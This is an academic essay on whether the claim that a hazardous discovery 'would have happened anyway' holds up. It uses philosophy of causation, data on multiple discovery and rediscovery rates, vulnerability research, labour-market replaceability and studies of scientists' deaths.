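# Counterfactual impact of hazardous discoveries and the "would have happened anyway" defense

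## The defense and what it has to show

The would-have-happened-anyway defense is the claim that a discovery did little or no harm because others would soon have made it anyway. Researchers use it when their work on a danger has made that danger easier to bring about. A physicist who checks whether a weapon is feasible may show everyone else that it is. A laboratory that alters a virus to learn how outbreaks start then has the altered virus, and a method for making AI systems better behaved may make them more useful to people who want to misuse them. The defense is partly a claim about history, so evidence can support or weaken it, but the evidence has to bear on what would have happened without the discovery.

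Geoffrey Hinton gave a well-known example of the defense in an interview with The New York Times (2023) published on 1 May. Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks (mathematical systems that learn skills from data) underlies current AI, and he had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He said that part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

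### Three claims in one remark

Hinton's remark can mean that his work made no difference, so the world of 2023 would have looked much the same without him. It can also mean that without him the same systems would have come a little later. The word "excuse" also implies that he is therefore not to blame. People who use the defense tend to move between these claims without noticing, but what supports one often doesn't support the others. "Somebody else would have" is true whether the discovery would have come a week later or forty years later, but it is natural to say that little changed only if the delay would have been a week.

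Hinton's career shows how much the remark leaves unspecified. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a neural network that learned to identify common objects in photographs, and companies built on that system for years afterwards. But he had taken up neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, when, according to The New York Times, few researchers believed in the idea. Having so few researchers in the field makes it harder to identify who "somebody else" would have been, though it does not prove that he was irreplaceable. Someone who might have built the 2012 system would not necessarily have kept the subject going through the decades before it.

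The claim about blame can also rest on ignorance of the risks. In an interview that Sun (2025) reported, Hinton said that he had no guilty regret because he had expected AI to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". This defense would hold even if nobody else could have done his work, but it does not help a researcher who knows the risks and goes ahead. Years ago, when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, Hinton used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the American bomb laboratory, on the pull of a "technically sweet" problem, which explains a choice without excusing it. Whether replaceability excuses anyone is a moral question that dates alone cannot settle. The dates still matter because anyone who claims that others would have done the same has to be right about that.

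### The comparison world

Someone who says a discovery made little difference is comparing what happened with a comparison world, an imagined course of events in which one stated thing, such as a paper or a person, is absent. The discovery's counterfactual impact is the difference between the two. One part of that impact that is easy to express as a number is the lead time, *t′ − t*, where *t* is the date of the discovery and *t′* is the date it would have been made in the comparison world.

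Nobody knows *t′*, so an estimate should give a range of possible dates with a probability for each. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival would have published one year later and a 10% chance that the field would have needed twenty years. A defender can truthfully say that somebody else would probably have made the discovery within a year. But the average lead time is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 years, and two of those years come from the unlikely case. The defense usually has evidence only that the discovery would probably have come soon, which doesn't show that the average lead time is short.

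There may not even be a true date for the estimate to match. In his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis discussed a related case, in which an event had an 88% chance of happening given some cause and would have had a 3% chance without it. Some philosophers hold that, if the event does happen, there is a small chance that it "would have happened anyway", and that we cannot tell whether it would have. Lewis rejected the idea that the world must contain a definite fact of that sort. On his view the chances are all there is, and something that raises the chance by a large enough factor is a cause outright. Applied to discoveries, this means that a flat "it would have happened" often claims more than there is to know. A defender can hope to show only how likely the discovery was by a given date without the accused.

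Lead time matters because it determines what a discovery adds to the world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one. The discovery's value is therefore "the value of having the information available earlier than it otherwise would have been", rather than the value of the information itself. In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2014) reproduces this passage and largely endorses it. Bostrom was writing about mathematicians who win the Fields Medal for solving problems that others might soon have solved, but his rule applies equally to hazardous discoveries, where the harm is that of having the hazard sooner.

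This partly supports the defense, because a critic who blames a researcher for every consequence of a discovery overcounts if someone else would have made it anyway. But Bostrom adds that having a solution even slightly sooner can be immensely valuable, most plausibly when someone uses it immediately or when it allows further work that is itself important and urgent. By the same reasoning, having a dangerous method slightly sooner can be very harmful if a hostile group can use it the same week, or if it lets several laboratories start on the next, more dangerous step.

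### What has been taken away

The answer also depends on what the comparison world leaves out. In an invented case, a chemist in a government program for defense against chemical weapons finds a shorter route to a nerve agent and publishes it. If we remove only the publication, her colleagues still know the route, and a version leaks or appears elsewhere after six months. If we remove the experiment, she runs it the following year, since it was next on her list. If we remove the chemist, the program hires someone with other interests, who comes upon the route after four years. If we remove the whole program, nobody has the money or permission to look, and the route stays unknown for twenty years. "It would have happened anyway" could fairly describe the first of these worlds but not the last, so the claim is indefinite unless the defender says what has been removed.

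Haggstrom gives a purer case from mathematics. Two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. He asks the reader to assume that the groups worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that if neither group had found a proof, it would have taken another ten years. (He says that the second assumption is plainly false and the ten years pure speculation.) If only one of the papers were removed, the proof would still arrive on the same day, so each paper's lead time is zero. Removing both would delay the proof by ten years. On Bostrom's accounting, each paper is therefore worthless but the pair is worth a decade. Haggstrom rightly finds this strange, since each paper contains the whole of what was valuable.

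If the theorem had been a dangerous result, each group could correctly say that its paper made no difference. Their individual impacts would add up to zero, even though together the groups would have brought the danger forward by ten years. So when several parties use the defense about the same discovery, it is worth asking what would happen if they all stopped.

How we imagine removing a discovery can also matter. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, illustrates this by asking what he would have eaten for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. If there was none because he had not gone shopping, there was probably no bread either. If his children had finished the oatmeal, he would have had bread. He proposes imagining a surgical change that removes the oatmeal and affects nothing else. For a paper, that means supposing it simply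 absent. A censor who suppressed it might alert rivals that there was something to find, and a failed experiment might persuade them that there was not. Either effect would add a second change to the comparison.

Surgery of this kind does not settle which later events to hold fixed. Virmajoki argues that when one thing affects another both directly and through a third, one may hold the third fixed or let it vary, provided one says which. For hazardous research, the third thing is very often the effort of rivals. Suppose a second laboratory was three months behind when the first one published. If the second laboratory entered the field because of an earlier announcement by the first, the three-month gap understates the lead time, because without the first laboratory's work the second would have started much later or not at all. Holding the second laboratory's effort fixed would measure only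 the effect of the final paper.

Lewis ran into the same trouble with economic history. To say which bankruptcies would have happened without a depression, one must decide how to treat firms that the depression brought into existence. He observed that the farther a supposition departs from what happened, the less control we have over the answer, and he suggested breaking a big event into parts and asking about each. It is indeed easier to say what would have happened without one paper than without a forty-year research program. But the question we can answer most confidently is often the one whose answer most favors the researcher, and answers about the parts need not add up to an answer about the whole, as the two proofs of Parisi's conjecture show.

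### Hastening and causing

A researcher can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, so the defense does not show that the researcher didn't cause it. In an example from Lewis's "Causation as Influence" (2000), Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the flying glass a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet nobody doubts that she broke it. Lewis calls her throw a preempting cause and Billy's a backup. His 1973 paper "Causation" had already allowed for such cases, in which one event causes another that would still have occurred without it. A research team that publishes a month ahead of its rivals is in Suzy's position. The rivals are relevant to how much difference the team made, but the team still caused the outcome.

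Cases like this are a problem for the simplest theory of causation as difference-making, on which *c* caused *e* if *e* would not have occurred without *c*. Lewis takes one repair from the philosopher L. A. Paul, on which *e* depends on *c* if, without *c*, *e* would have occurred later or not at all. On this test, any discovery with a lead time above zero counts as a cause of the danger's arrival. Ignoring timing would rule out too many causes. The Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually without being hanged, as everyone does, but that does not mean the hanging didn't kill him.

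Jonathan Bennett argued in *Event-causation* (1987) that ordinary thinking treats hastening an event quite differently from delaying it. In his example, heavy rain falls on a forest in April, and in June lightning sets the forest on fire. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May and the June fire would not have happened, but it seems absurd to say that the rain caused the June fire. The lightning caused it, and we say so without asking whether the forest would have burned some other year. Bennett proposed that to cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never".

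Bennett soon gave up this asymmetry, and Lewis thought that delayers should count as causes too. Drawing on work by Penelope Mackie (1992), Lewis suggested that we hesitate to call the rain a cause because it prevented an earlier fire that would have prevented the later one, and when both "caused" and "prevented" apply, we settle on "prevented". Torpe Touborg's *Hasteners and delayers* (2018) defends the ordinary judgment with a different test, on which something causes an event only if the event could more easily have failed to occur without it. On that test the number of rivals would matter, because losing the first team would have made a discovery much less secure if one competitor was close behind, but hardly less secure if twenty were. The dispute is mostly about delayers like the rain, though. Lewis, Paul and Torpe Touborg all count ordinary hasteners as causes, and a researcher who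 brings a danger forward is an ordinary hastener.

However, it takes very little to be a cause. Lewis noticed that if any change in timing is enough, then a distant planet whose gravity slightly shifts Suzy's rock helps to cause the shattering. His answer was that we may ignore negligible differences, just as we may call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. I think the claim that a discovery made "no difference" is best read this way, as meaning that the difference was small enough to ignore.

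The defense requires only that the difference between the actual world and one in which these researchers did not make the discovery be too small to matter. How small it must be depends on what can go wrong in the time before someone else would have made the discovery. A month is negligible in the history of pure mathematics but may matter during a war.

A discoverer can also affect more than timing. Lewis eventually allowed causes to affect how an event happens, as well as when and whether it does. Without the hanging, for example, Kelly would have died in a different manner. A second discoverer might have kept the dangerous result secret, released it with a countermeasure, or sold it. Two comparison worlds with the same lead time can therefore differ greatly in harm. In some of them, the actual discoverer compares favorably because the person next in line was more reckless.

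### What a defender has to answer

A defender therefore has to say how soon others would have made the discovery. That depends partly on the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else independently makes a discovery that has not become public. The defender also has to say who the others would have been, at least by type, because a university group that publishes openly would have left the world with different dangers than a military laboratory that publishes nothing. Hinton referred only to "somebody," without saying who or when.

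It also matters whether the discovery changed what those others were doing. Rivals who were already at work are good evidence of a short lead time, but a defender can't cite rivals who joined after hearing the news as proof that the discovery was coming anyway, because they are evidence of its influence.

The remaining question is how much harm resulted from the earlier discovery. Discovering a dangerous virus six months earlier may matter little if clinics already have a vaccine, but it may matter a great deal if the vaccine is five months from approval, because most of the extra exposure then comes before anyone is protected.

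## How often someone else makes the same discovery

The evidence that discoveries are inevitable begins with cases in which several people made the same discovery independently. Galileo and three other observers each discovered sunspots in 1611. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's telephone filing reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray's. "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 such cases, and in 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported 261. Merton called a discovery made independently by two or more parties a multiple, and one made by a single party a singleton.

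Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gives the usual explanation, that a problem's solution becomes virtually inevitable once a field has the necessary knowledge and tools and enough investigators are working on it. In a 1961 paper he had gone further, hypothesizing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including the apparent singletons (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work). On this view, singletons look unique only because the first publication stops everyone else. A chemist who reads that a rival has solved her problem moves on to another one, so there is no record that she would have solved it later.

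The historian John Hedley Brooke sums up the idea as singletons being "merely forestalled multiples", and he counts Merton's appeal to the behavior of scientists among the more plausible arguments for it. Merton argued that scientists would have little reason to care so much about being first if they did not think others were close behind. He also cited Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death and were made again by other people. Merton held that even a great scientist's discoveries would all have been made eventually, but by many lesser scientists instead of one person.

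If Merton was right, every discovery would eventually have been made by someone else, though perhaps much later. Ogburn and Thomas counted the laws of heredity as a multiple discovery because Gregor Mendel published them in 1865 and three botanists found them again in 1900. They also counted a theorem about hexagons that Pascal proved in 1639 and Maclaurin around 1720.

### What a list of multiples leaves out

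A list of multiples is not enough to work out how common they are. Matt Clancy, in his research review *How common is independent discovery*, points out that such lists show only that several people can have the same idea. Ogburn and Thomas did not survey all ideas, so their 148 cases have no denominator. Multiples would be the norm if those cases came from 200 discoveries, but rare if they came from a million. The cases also come from histories of science, which focus on famous discoveries and disputes over who made them.

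It is also hard to define when two discoveries are the same. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, the innovation researcher Michaël Bikard recalls that critics harshly criticized the 1922 list for being vague about this. The vagueness matters more when judging hazardous work than when assigning credit. One group may show that a toxin could in theory be made more stable, while another has a procedure that works. A historian might reasonably list them as co-discoverers, but only the second group's result would help someone who wanted to use the toxin.

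Merton acknowledged in 1963 that we usually know which scientists made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Without that number, nobody can say how many competent people must work on a problem to make a solution likely by a given date. Merton worried that if a funder considered duplicate research wasteful and paid only one team, a discovery that had been inevitable might no longer be. The same reasoning applies to dangerous research, where having fewer teams might be the goal. A discovery can be close to certain with twelve laboratories looking for it and unlikely with two, so whether it is inevitable depends on the level of effort as well as on the discovery itself.

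Singletons can't settle the matter either. Once a result is public, hardly anyone tries to find it independently, so we would expect to see no second discoverer whether Merton were right or the first discoverer were irreplaceable. Merton's hypothesis is consistent with any singleton, which makes it hard to test with the historical record.

Chance is another explanation for why some discoveries have one discoverer and others have three. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton treats chance as the primary cause of scientific creativity, with logic, genius and the intellectual climate raising or limiting the odds. The simplest chance model works like a lottery in which many people each have a small chance of making a certain discovery. The number who succeed follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* successes is *e*^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!, where μ is the average number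 of successes. If μ = 1, there is a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do.

In that world about 42% of the discoveries that anyone makes are multiples, so a historian could compile a long list of them. Yet more than a third of the possible discoveries are never made. If one successful discoverer had not tried, the others' chances would have been unchanged, and the probability that all of them failed would still be about 37%. The defense would therefore be false in more than a third of cases, even though multiples are common. We also can't learn from the historical record how many discoveries nobody makes, because different versions of the chance model produce the same mix of singletons, doubles and triples but give different values for that number.

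### Counts with a denominator

Clancy brings together several attempts to count multiples among all the work in a field. The oldest is a survey that Warren Hagstrom conducted in 1966 and published in 1974. Of the 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists he asked, about 63% said that someone else had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said that this had already happened with their current project. Clancy assumes that the respondents were on average halfway through their projects and doubles the figure, which gives a risk of about 2.5% per project.

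The two answers are more compatible than they seem. A scientist who has a 2.5% risk of being beaten to a discovery on each project has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once in forty projects. Most scientists can therefore have a story about a rival who got there first, even though no rival beat them on most of their projects.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein counted how often structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, independently made the same discovery. Teams normally submit each finished model to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until publication. A team that has finished its work therefore appears in the data even if another team publishes first. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. This is probably the best of the counts, since it covers almost the whole field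 and avoids much of Merton's forestalling problem. It still leaves out teams that gave up before they had a model to submit, and it treats work on closely related proteins as the same discovery.

Painter and colleagues searched articles on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical terms that were new to the field, reasoning that a new term usually signals an idea borrowed from another discipline. Of the 3,488 new terms that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this rate is too high because the same author may have published two of the papers, and he suggests that 2 to 3% is plausible here too. That adjustment is a judgment, so this study gives the 2 to 3% range less independent support than it appears to when listed with the other two.

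When scientists repeatedly cite the same two papers side by side in one set of parentheses, Bikard infers that they regard the papers as sharing credit for a discovery. His algorithm found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. Dividing pairs by papers gives less than 0.04%, but most papers could not have qualified, because each paper in a pair needed at least five citations and the algorithm needed the full text of at least three articles that cited both. The figure would be about 0.4% if one paper in ten met these conditions, and almost 4% if only one in a hundred did. The pairs are useful for comparing what happens to similar ideas, but they leave the rate of multiple discoveries uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

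Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and gets 0.02%, even counting every dispute as a true multiple. This is a poor estimate of how often two people invent the same thing, because an interference required both parties to apply and the office to notice the overlap. An inventor who abandoned her work after seeing a competitor's product on sale would not be in the data.

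All of these studies count people who made the same discovery at nearly the same time. The "would have happened anyway" defense depends on the rediscovery rate, which also covers people who would have made the discovery later.

### From coincidences to waiting times

Clancy uses the chance of being scooped to estimate roughly how likely an abandoned idea is to stay undiscovered. Suppose a project takes a year, and there is a 2 to 3% chance that a rival publishes the result in that time. If the researcher drops the project and the rivals carry on as before, there is still a 2 to 3% chance each year that one of them publishes. If *p* is this yearly rediscovery rate, the chance that nobody has found the idea after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After twenty years, that chance is 67% if *p* is 2% and 54% if *p* is 3%.

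So more than half of ideas would still have no second discoverer after twenty years. The average wait, 1/*p*, would be between 33 and 50 years. If the project takes two years instead of one, the same risk of being beaten to the discovery is spread over twice the time, and 74 to 82% of ideas would still have no second discoverer after twenty years. For an ordinary piece of research, the claim that "somebody else would soon have done it" is more likely to be false than true.

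Clancy is cautious about this calculation because the rate may not be constant. As a field fills in the surrounding knowledge, a missing result may become more obvious, or the field may move on and leave it behind. Some evidence for long waits comes from the Cold War, which separated Soviet and American mathematicians for decades and left each side with results that the other lacked. The calculation also assumes the same rate for every idea, which hides large differences between ideas.

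If half of all ideas had a rediscovery rate of 5% a year and nobody would ever find the other half again, the average rate would be 2.5%, in the middle of Clancy's range. After twenty years, 68% of ideas would still not have been found again, made up of the entire second group and about a third of the first. If every idea had a rate of 2.5%, the figure would be 60%. A researcher who wants to use the defense therefore has to show that her discovery belonged to the group that others would eventually have found, rather than rely on the average.

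Patent rejections provide a separate check on how often inventions are repeated, because examiners reject applications for inventions that already exist. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners later cited about 14% of them when rejecting a new application for lack of novelty. Many of those applications only partly overlapped with the old patent, and the applicant could narrow the claims and try again. Clancy uses other data on how often applications fail to estimate that at most 57% of the rejections ended the application. Multiplying 14% by 57% gives 8% over ten years, or about 0.8% a year.

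The 8% figure for patents is lower than the rate for scientific papers, which would imply that somebody rediscovers 18 to 26% of results within a decade. Clancy himself hesitates to rely on the 8%. It leaves out inventors who searched the patent records, found that they were too late and never applied, which makes it too low. It also includes people who knew about the earlier patent and tried to get a slightly altered copy past the examiner, which makes it too high. Nobody knows which error is larger.

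### Foreseen dangers and accidental findings

Far more teams compete to make the most famous discoveries than the average one. Hill and Stein measured this by predicting how many citations a protein's structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before they started, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. More teams worked on the more promising proteins, and the most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. In Hagstrom's earlier survey, more highly cited scientists were also more likely to have been beaten to a discovery.

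Clancy calculates that if an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years is 12%. He offers the 10% as an illustration and doesn't claim to have measured it, but at that rate the defense would still hold for some of the discoveries that people most want to defend.

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention* (2025) looks at important inventions. Potter took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's list of historic inventions and looked for other people who had worked on each. He found that others had worked independently on 105 of them (55%). In 72 cases (38%), more than one party succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing about one another. The proportion changed little over the period and was similar for chemical, mechanical and electrical inventions.

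These figures are more than ten times the rate for protein structures. The importance of the inventions explains part of the gap, but Potter also used a more generous standard. He counted a description of an idea if it included a mechanism that might plausibly have worked, and he did not require the efforts to fall in the same year. For example, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, and Bell Laboratories sought to patent its own in 1948. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working device with the materials he had. His patent shows that the idea could occur to someone else, but not that anyone else was close to building a working transistor in 1948.

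Potter tried to exclude people who had copied, such as Thomas Hancock, who developed a process for hardening rubber in England, apparently after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. In many other cases there was less evidence, and Potter generally trusted historians who called the efforts independent. If some of those efforts weren't independent, the real proportion of multiples is lower than 38%.

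When many people already foresee a danger, someone else would probably have confirmed it soon anyway. Suppose that everyone who studies a certain virus wonders whether it could spread through the air, and five laboratories have applied for funding to find out. The laboratory that publishes first has probably provided the answer only a little sooner than another would have. But suppose a student notices, during a failed experiment on something else, that a common additive makes the virus resist disinfectant. Nobody was looking for this, so without the student it could have stayed unknown for decades, even though everyone who reads the paper will immediately see why it matters.

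Clancy thinks that fragility is greatest for ideas of this second kind, whose importance nobody sees until someone has found them. Potter has some evidence against this. His list includes inventions and discoveries whose value people recognized only later, such as electrical induction, yet the overall rate of multiples was high. He calls this evidence weak because he did not compare the two groups. The list also leaves out discoveries that nobody made, and those made only once had little chance of being included.

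Research on a popular topic can also produce an accidental finding. Forty laboratories may work on the virus in the example without any of them having a reason to test the additive, so a defender who cites all forty as potential discoverers has overcounted. The relevant laboratories are those that would have run a similar experiment for some other reason and would have understood the result. Old grant applications and conference programs are better evidence of which laboratories those were than the reaction to the published paper.

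### When nobody knows the rate

A defender can rarely say whether a discovery had five rivals or none. Averaging the possible rates of rediscovery to account for this uncertainty gives the wrong answer.

Suppose it is equally likely that several groups were close to a discovery, with a rediscovery rate of 50% a year, or that nobody else was looking, with a rate of 2.5% a year. The expected wait for rediscovery is two years in the first case and forty in the second, so the overall expected wait is (2 + 40) / 2 = 21 years. Averaging the rates first gives 26.25% a year and a wait of a little under four years, which understates the discovery's impact by a factor of about five.

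The error arises because the waiting time is one divided by the rate, so low rates account for most of the delay. Raising the rate from 50% to 60% a year shortens the wait by four months, while lowering it from 2.5% to 2% lengthens the wait by ten years. Someone estimating lead time should therefore spend most of her effort on the possibility that nobody was close, even if it seems less likely than the alternative.

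In this example, the chance that someone else would have made the discovery within four years is better than even. But there is a 30% chance that it would still be unknown after twenty years, compared with 0.2% if the rate were known to be 26.25%. Any harm that depends on how long people live with the danger will come mostly from that 30% of cases.

If a discovery stays secret, time can show whether rediscovery is fast or slow. If rivals had a 50% chance of finding it each year, there would be only a 3% chance that nobody else found it in five years. After five years without a rediscovery, the probability of the slow case therefore rises from 50% to about 97%. Publishing at once prevents this evidence from accumulating, so the researcher can go on believing that her rivals were a few months behind.

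A defender can fairly reply that no field stands still for forty years, because instruments get cheaper and neighboring problems get solved. Suppose the slow rate starts at 2.5% but doubles every five years. The expected wait in the slow case then drops from forty years to about twelve, and the overall expected lead time drops from 21 years to about seven. This helps the defense a lot, but it depends on knowing that the field was moving toward the discovery. Even so, seven years is nearly twice the estimate based on the average rate.

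### Software flaws found in secret

Measuring rediscovery directly requires a set of discoveries that their finders kept secret and a record of which ones other people later made. Cavendish's unpublished work was a small set of this kind, and computer security has larger ones. A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to break into a system. An intelligence agency that finds one can report it to the program's maker, who will repair it, or keep it for the agency's own operations. If the agency keeps it, everyone who uses the program remains exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw, so the agency's choice depends on the rediscovery rate.

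In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla argued that if other people seldom find the same flaw, then finding and publishing flaws may help attackers more than it protects users. His argument is the reverse of the would-have-happened-anyway defense. Andy Ozment replied the same year in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* with cases in which Microsoft had credited separate finders of the same flaw. A high rate of rediscovery helps justify a researcher's decision to publish a flaw, because attackers would have found it without her, but it weakens the case for an agency that keeps flaws secret.

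Two 2017 studies found quite different rates of rediscovery for software flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation checked how many flaws from a private group's secret collection had since become public. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports in software makers' records and found a higher rate.

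The two stocks differ in ways that would produce such a gap. People who collect flaws for long-term use prefer obscure ones, which others are less likely to find. The makers' records include many shallow flaws in popular programs, where many researchers compete for rewards and often use similar tools. The RAND study would also miss a rediscovery by a foreign agency that kept quiet about it, so its rate is probably too low for the case that matters most, a capable adversary who does not publish. The higher rate is a better guide to easy flaws in heavily examined programs, but a poor guide to flaws that took an expert months to find.

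Both studies predate AI systems that can search large amounts of code for flaws. Such systems should raise the rediscovery rate, because they can search continuously and two parties who run the same model on the same program have a good chance of finding the same flaw. The rate could also rise for many old flaws at once. A flaw that had survived ten years of human inspection might have had a rediscovery rate of 1% a year until the first capable tool came out and 50% afterward. An agency that relied on the old figure would greatly overestimate how secret its stock of flaws was. A researcher who published an obscure flaw shortly before such a tool appeared would have a stronger defense than the 2017 rates suggest, provided that someone would really have used the tool on that program.

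## What happens when a researcher or a paper is removed

Rediscovery rates treat everyone else's efforts as fixed, but when a researcher stays out of a dangerous field, someone else may fill the vacancy. Replaceability is the degree to which another person would do the same work if one researcher did not. Most explicit reasoning about it comes from writers on career choice, who usually want to know how much good a person does by taking a job, but the same arithmetic applies to harm.

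In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turns the job down, the charity hires someone who saves nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. By the same reasoning, if a virologist would produce a dangerous strain in ten months and a substitute would need eleven, the virologist brings the strain forward by one month.

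MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than this. One reason is that the substitute has to come from somewhere. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticized what he called the Simple Analysis, which compares a person only with her immediate replacement. In reality, he argued, there is a chain of replacements. Suppose the virologist declines the post, and the substitute leaves a vaccine group to take it. The vaccine group hires a chemist from a diagnostics company, which can't find anyone and does without. If *V*(*x*, *J*) is the value of person *x*'s work in job *J*, with harm counting as negative, the effect of her refusal is

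[*V*(substitute, strain) − *V*(virologist, strain)] + [*V*(chemist, vaccine) − *V*(substitute, vaccine)] − *V*(chemist, diagnostics).

The Simple Analysis counts only the first bracket, which is slightly positive because the strain arrives a month later. The rest is negative if the chemist is worse at vaccine work than the substitute was, and the diagnostics company has lost a useful employee. The refusal could therefore do more harm than good, unless the virologist spends her time on something valuable, such as filling the empty diagnostics job. If the substitute had instead been doing the same dangerous research at a rival laboratory, the field would still be one researcher short after the post was filled.

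### How much labor a field loses

Few people could trace such a chain for a real vacancy, but economics offers an estimate of its average result. In *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, the career advice group 80,000 Hours examines how many extra jobs are created when one more person enters an occupation. In an ordinary labor market, the number is between zero and one. The newcomer lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave for better pay elsewhere.

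The size of the effect depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in wages. If *e*_d is the elasticity of employers' demand and *e*_s that of workers' supply, each entrant adds *e*_d / (*e*_s + *e*_d) jobs. That is half a job when the elasticities are equal, and a quarter when workers are three times as responsive as employers. The same fraction applies when someone leaves, so in the second case a departing researcher shrinks the field by a quarter of a job.

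The loss of a quarter of a researcher per departure is an average. Most departures would not change anyone's hiring plans, but a few would lead a laboratory to drop a post. As 80,000 Hours points out, if one extra worker seems to have no effect but a thousand do, then each has a thousandth of their combined effect in expectation. A researcher whose old laboratory simply hired someone else has seen the most likely outcome, which is compatible with an average loss well above zero.

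The fraction varies by occupation. It is close to zero where the number of places is fixed, as with training posts for British doctors and barristers. 80,000 Hours guesses that it is below a half in banking and consultancy, where workers can easily move to other industries. It guesses between a half and one for charities, where workers want that kind of work and tend to stay when pay falls. The fraction approaches one for very specialized employers who struggle to find suitable people. These are reasoned guesses, because economists have measured elasticities for few individual occupations.

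Hazardous research could fall anywhere in this range. If a government funds exactly twenty doctoral places and sixty good students apply, a student who declines one barely changes the size of the field. If an experienced researcher is one of four people able to run a certain procedure, her departure may shrink the field by nearly one whole researcher.

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn objects that many firms don't have a set number of jobs. They hire every applicant who is good enough, so taking a job displaces nobody and declining one leaves the firm with one fewer worker. A commenter replied that the standard for "good enough" slowly rises as more people enter the sector, so someone else eventually misses it. This reply applies well to science, where a professor may sincerely say that she takes every good student while the size of her next grant determines how good a student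 has to be. In the same discussion, Todd suggested that one more entrant usually adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs, and that diminishing returns make the extra work less valuable than the average. Neither reply answers Kuhn's more general complaint that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out the effect of a particular decision.

In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, which had popularized the idea of replaceability, apologized for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and for using that as a partial defense of harmful jobs. The argument shows only that the true impact is smaller than the direct impact, by an unknown amount. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and the person who got the offer was presumably the best candidate, perhaps by a wide margin. If the true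 impact is half the direct impact, a person who takes a very harmful job is still responsible for half of that harm.

MacAskill's example of a harmful job depends on the same unknown. He argues that Sophie makes nobody worse off by working as an engineer for a petrochemical company, since someone else would have taken the job and caused at least as much carbon dioxide to be emitted. That follows if the industry employs a fixed number of engineers. If her arrival adds half an engineer, the industry's emissions probably rise a little, and she has to justify the job by the good her donations do, which MacAskill treats as a separate argument.

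A substitute engineer does much the same work as the person she replaces. But researchers have more freedom to choose their problems, so a laboratory can fill a post within a month and still never make the discovery the first candidate would have made. Cases in which scientists disappeared help show what a field does without them.

### When eminent scientists die

A scientist's sudden death is a natural experiment because it is unrelated to how promising the field is. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists and found that their coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover.

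*Superstar Extinction*, the working-paper version by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), covers eminent scientists who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The economists matched each dead scientist's coauthors at American medical schools with similar scientists whose own eminent collaborators were still alive, then compared how the two groups' output changed. There were 5,267 pairs of coauthor and star, or about 47 coauthors for each death. If all 47 lost 5 to 8% of their output, the combined loss would equal the work of two to four of them, in addition to the dead scientist's own lost work.

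The pattern of losses suggests that substitution failed because the coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas, as Azoulay and colleagues conclude. Output fell most steeply among coauthors whose own topics were nearest to the star's. If the coauthors had lost only the star's skilled labor, those in the middle of working with the star should have suffered most, but the extra decline among close and recent collaborators was small and statistically insignificant. Coauthors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency did no worse than the rest. Even so, the average coauthor kept more than nine-tenths of her output.

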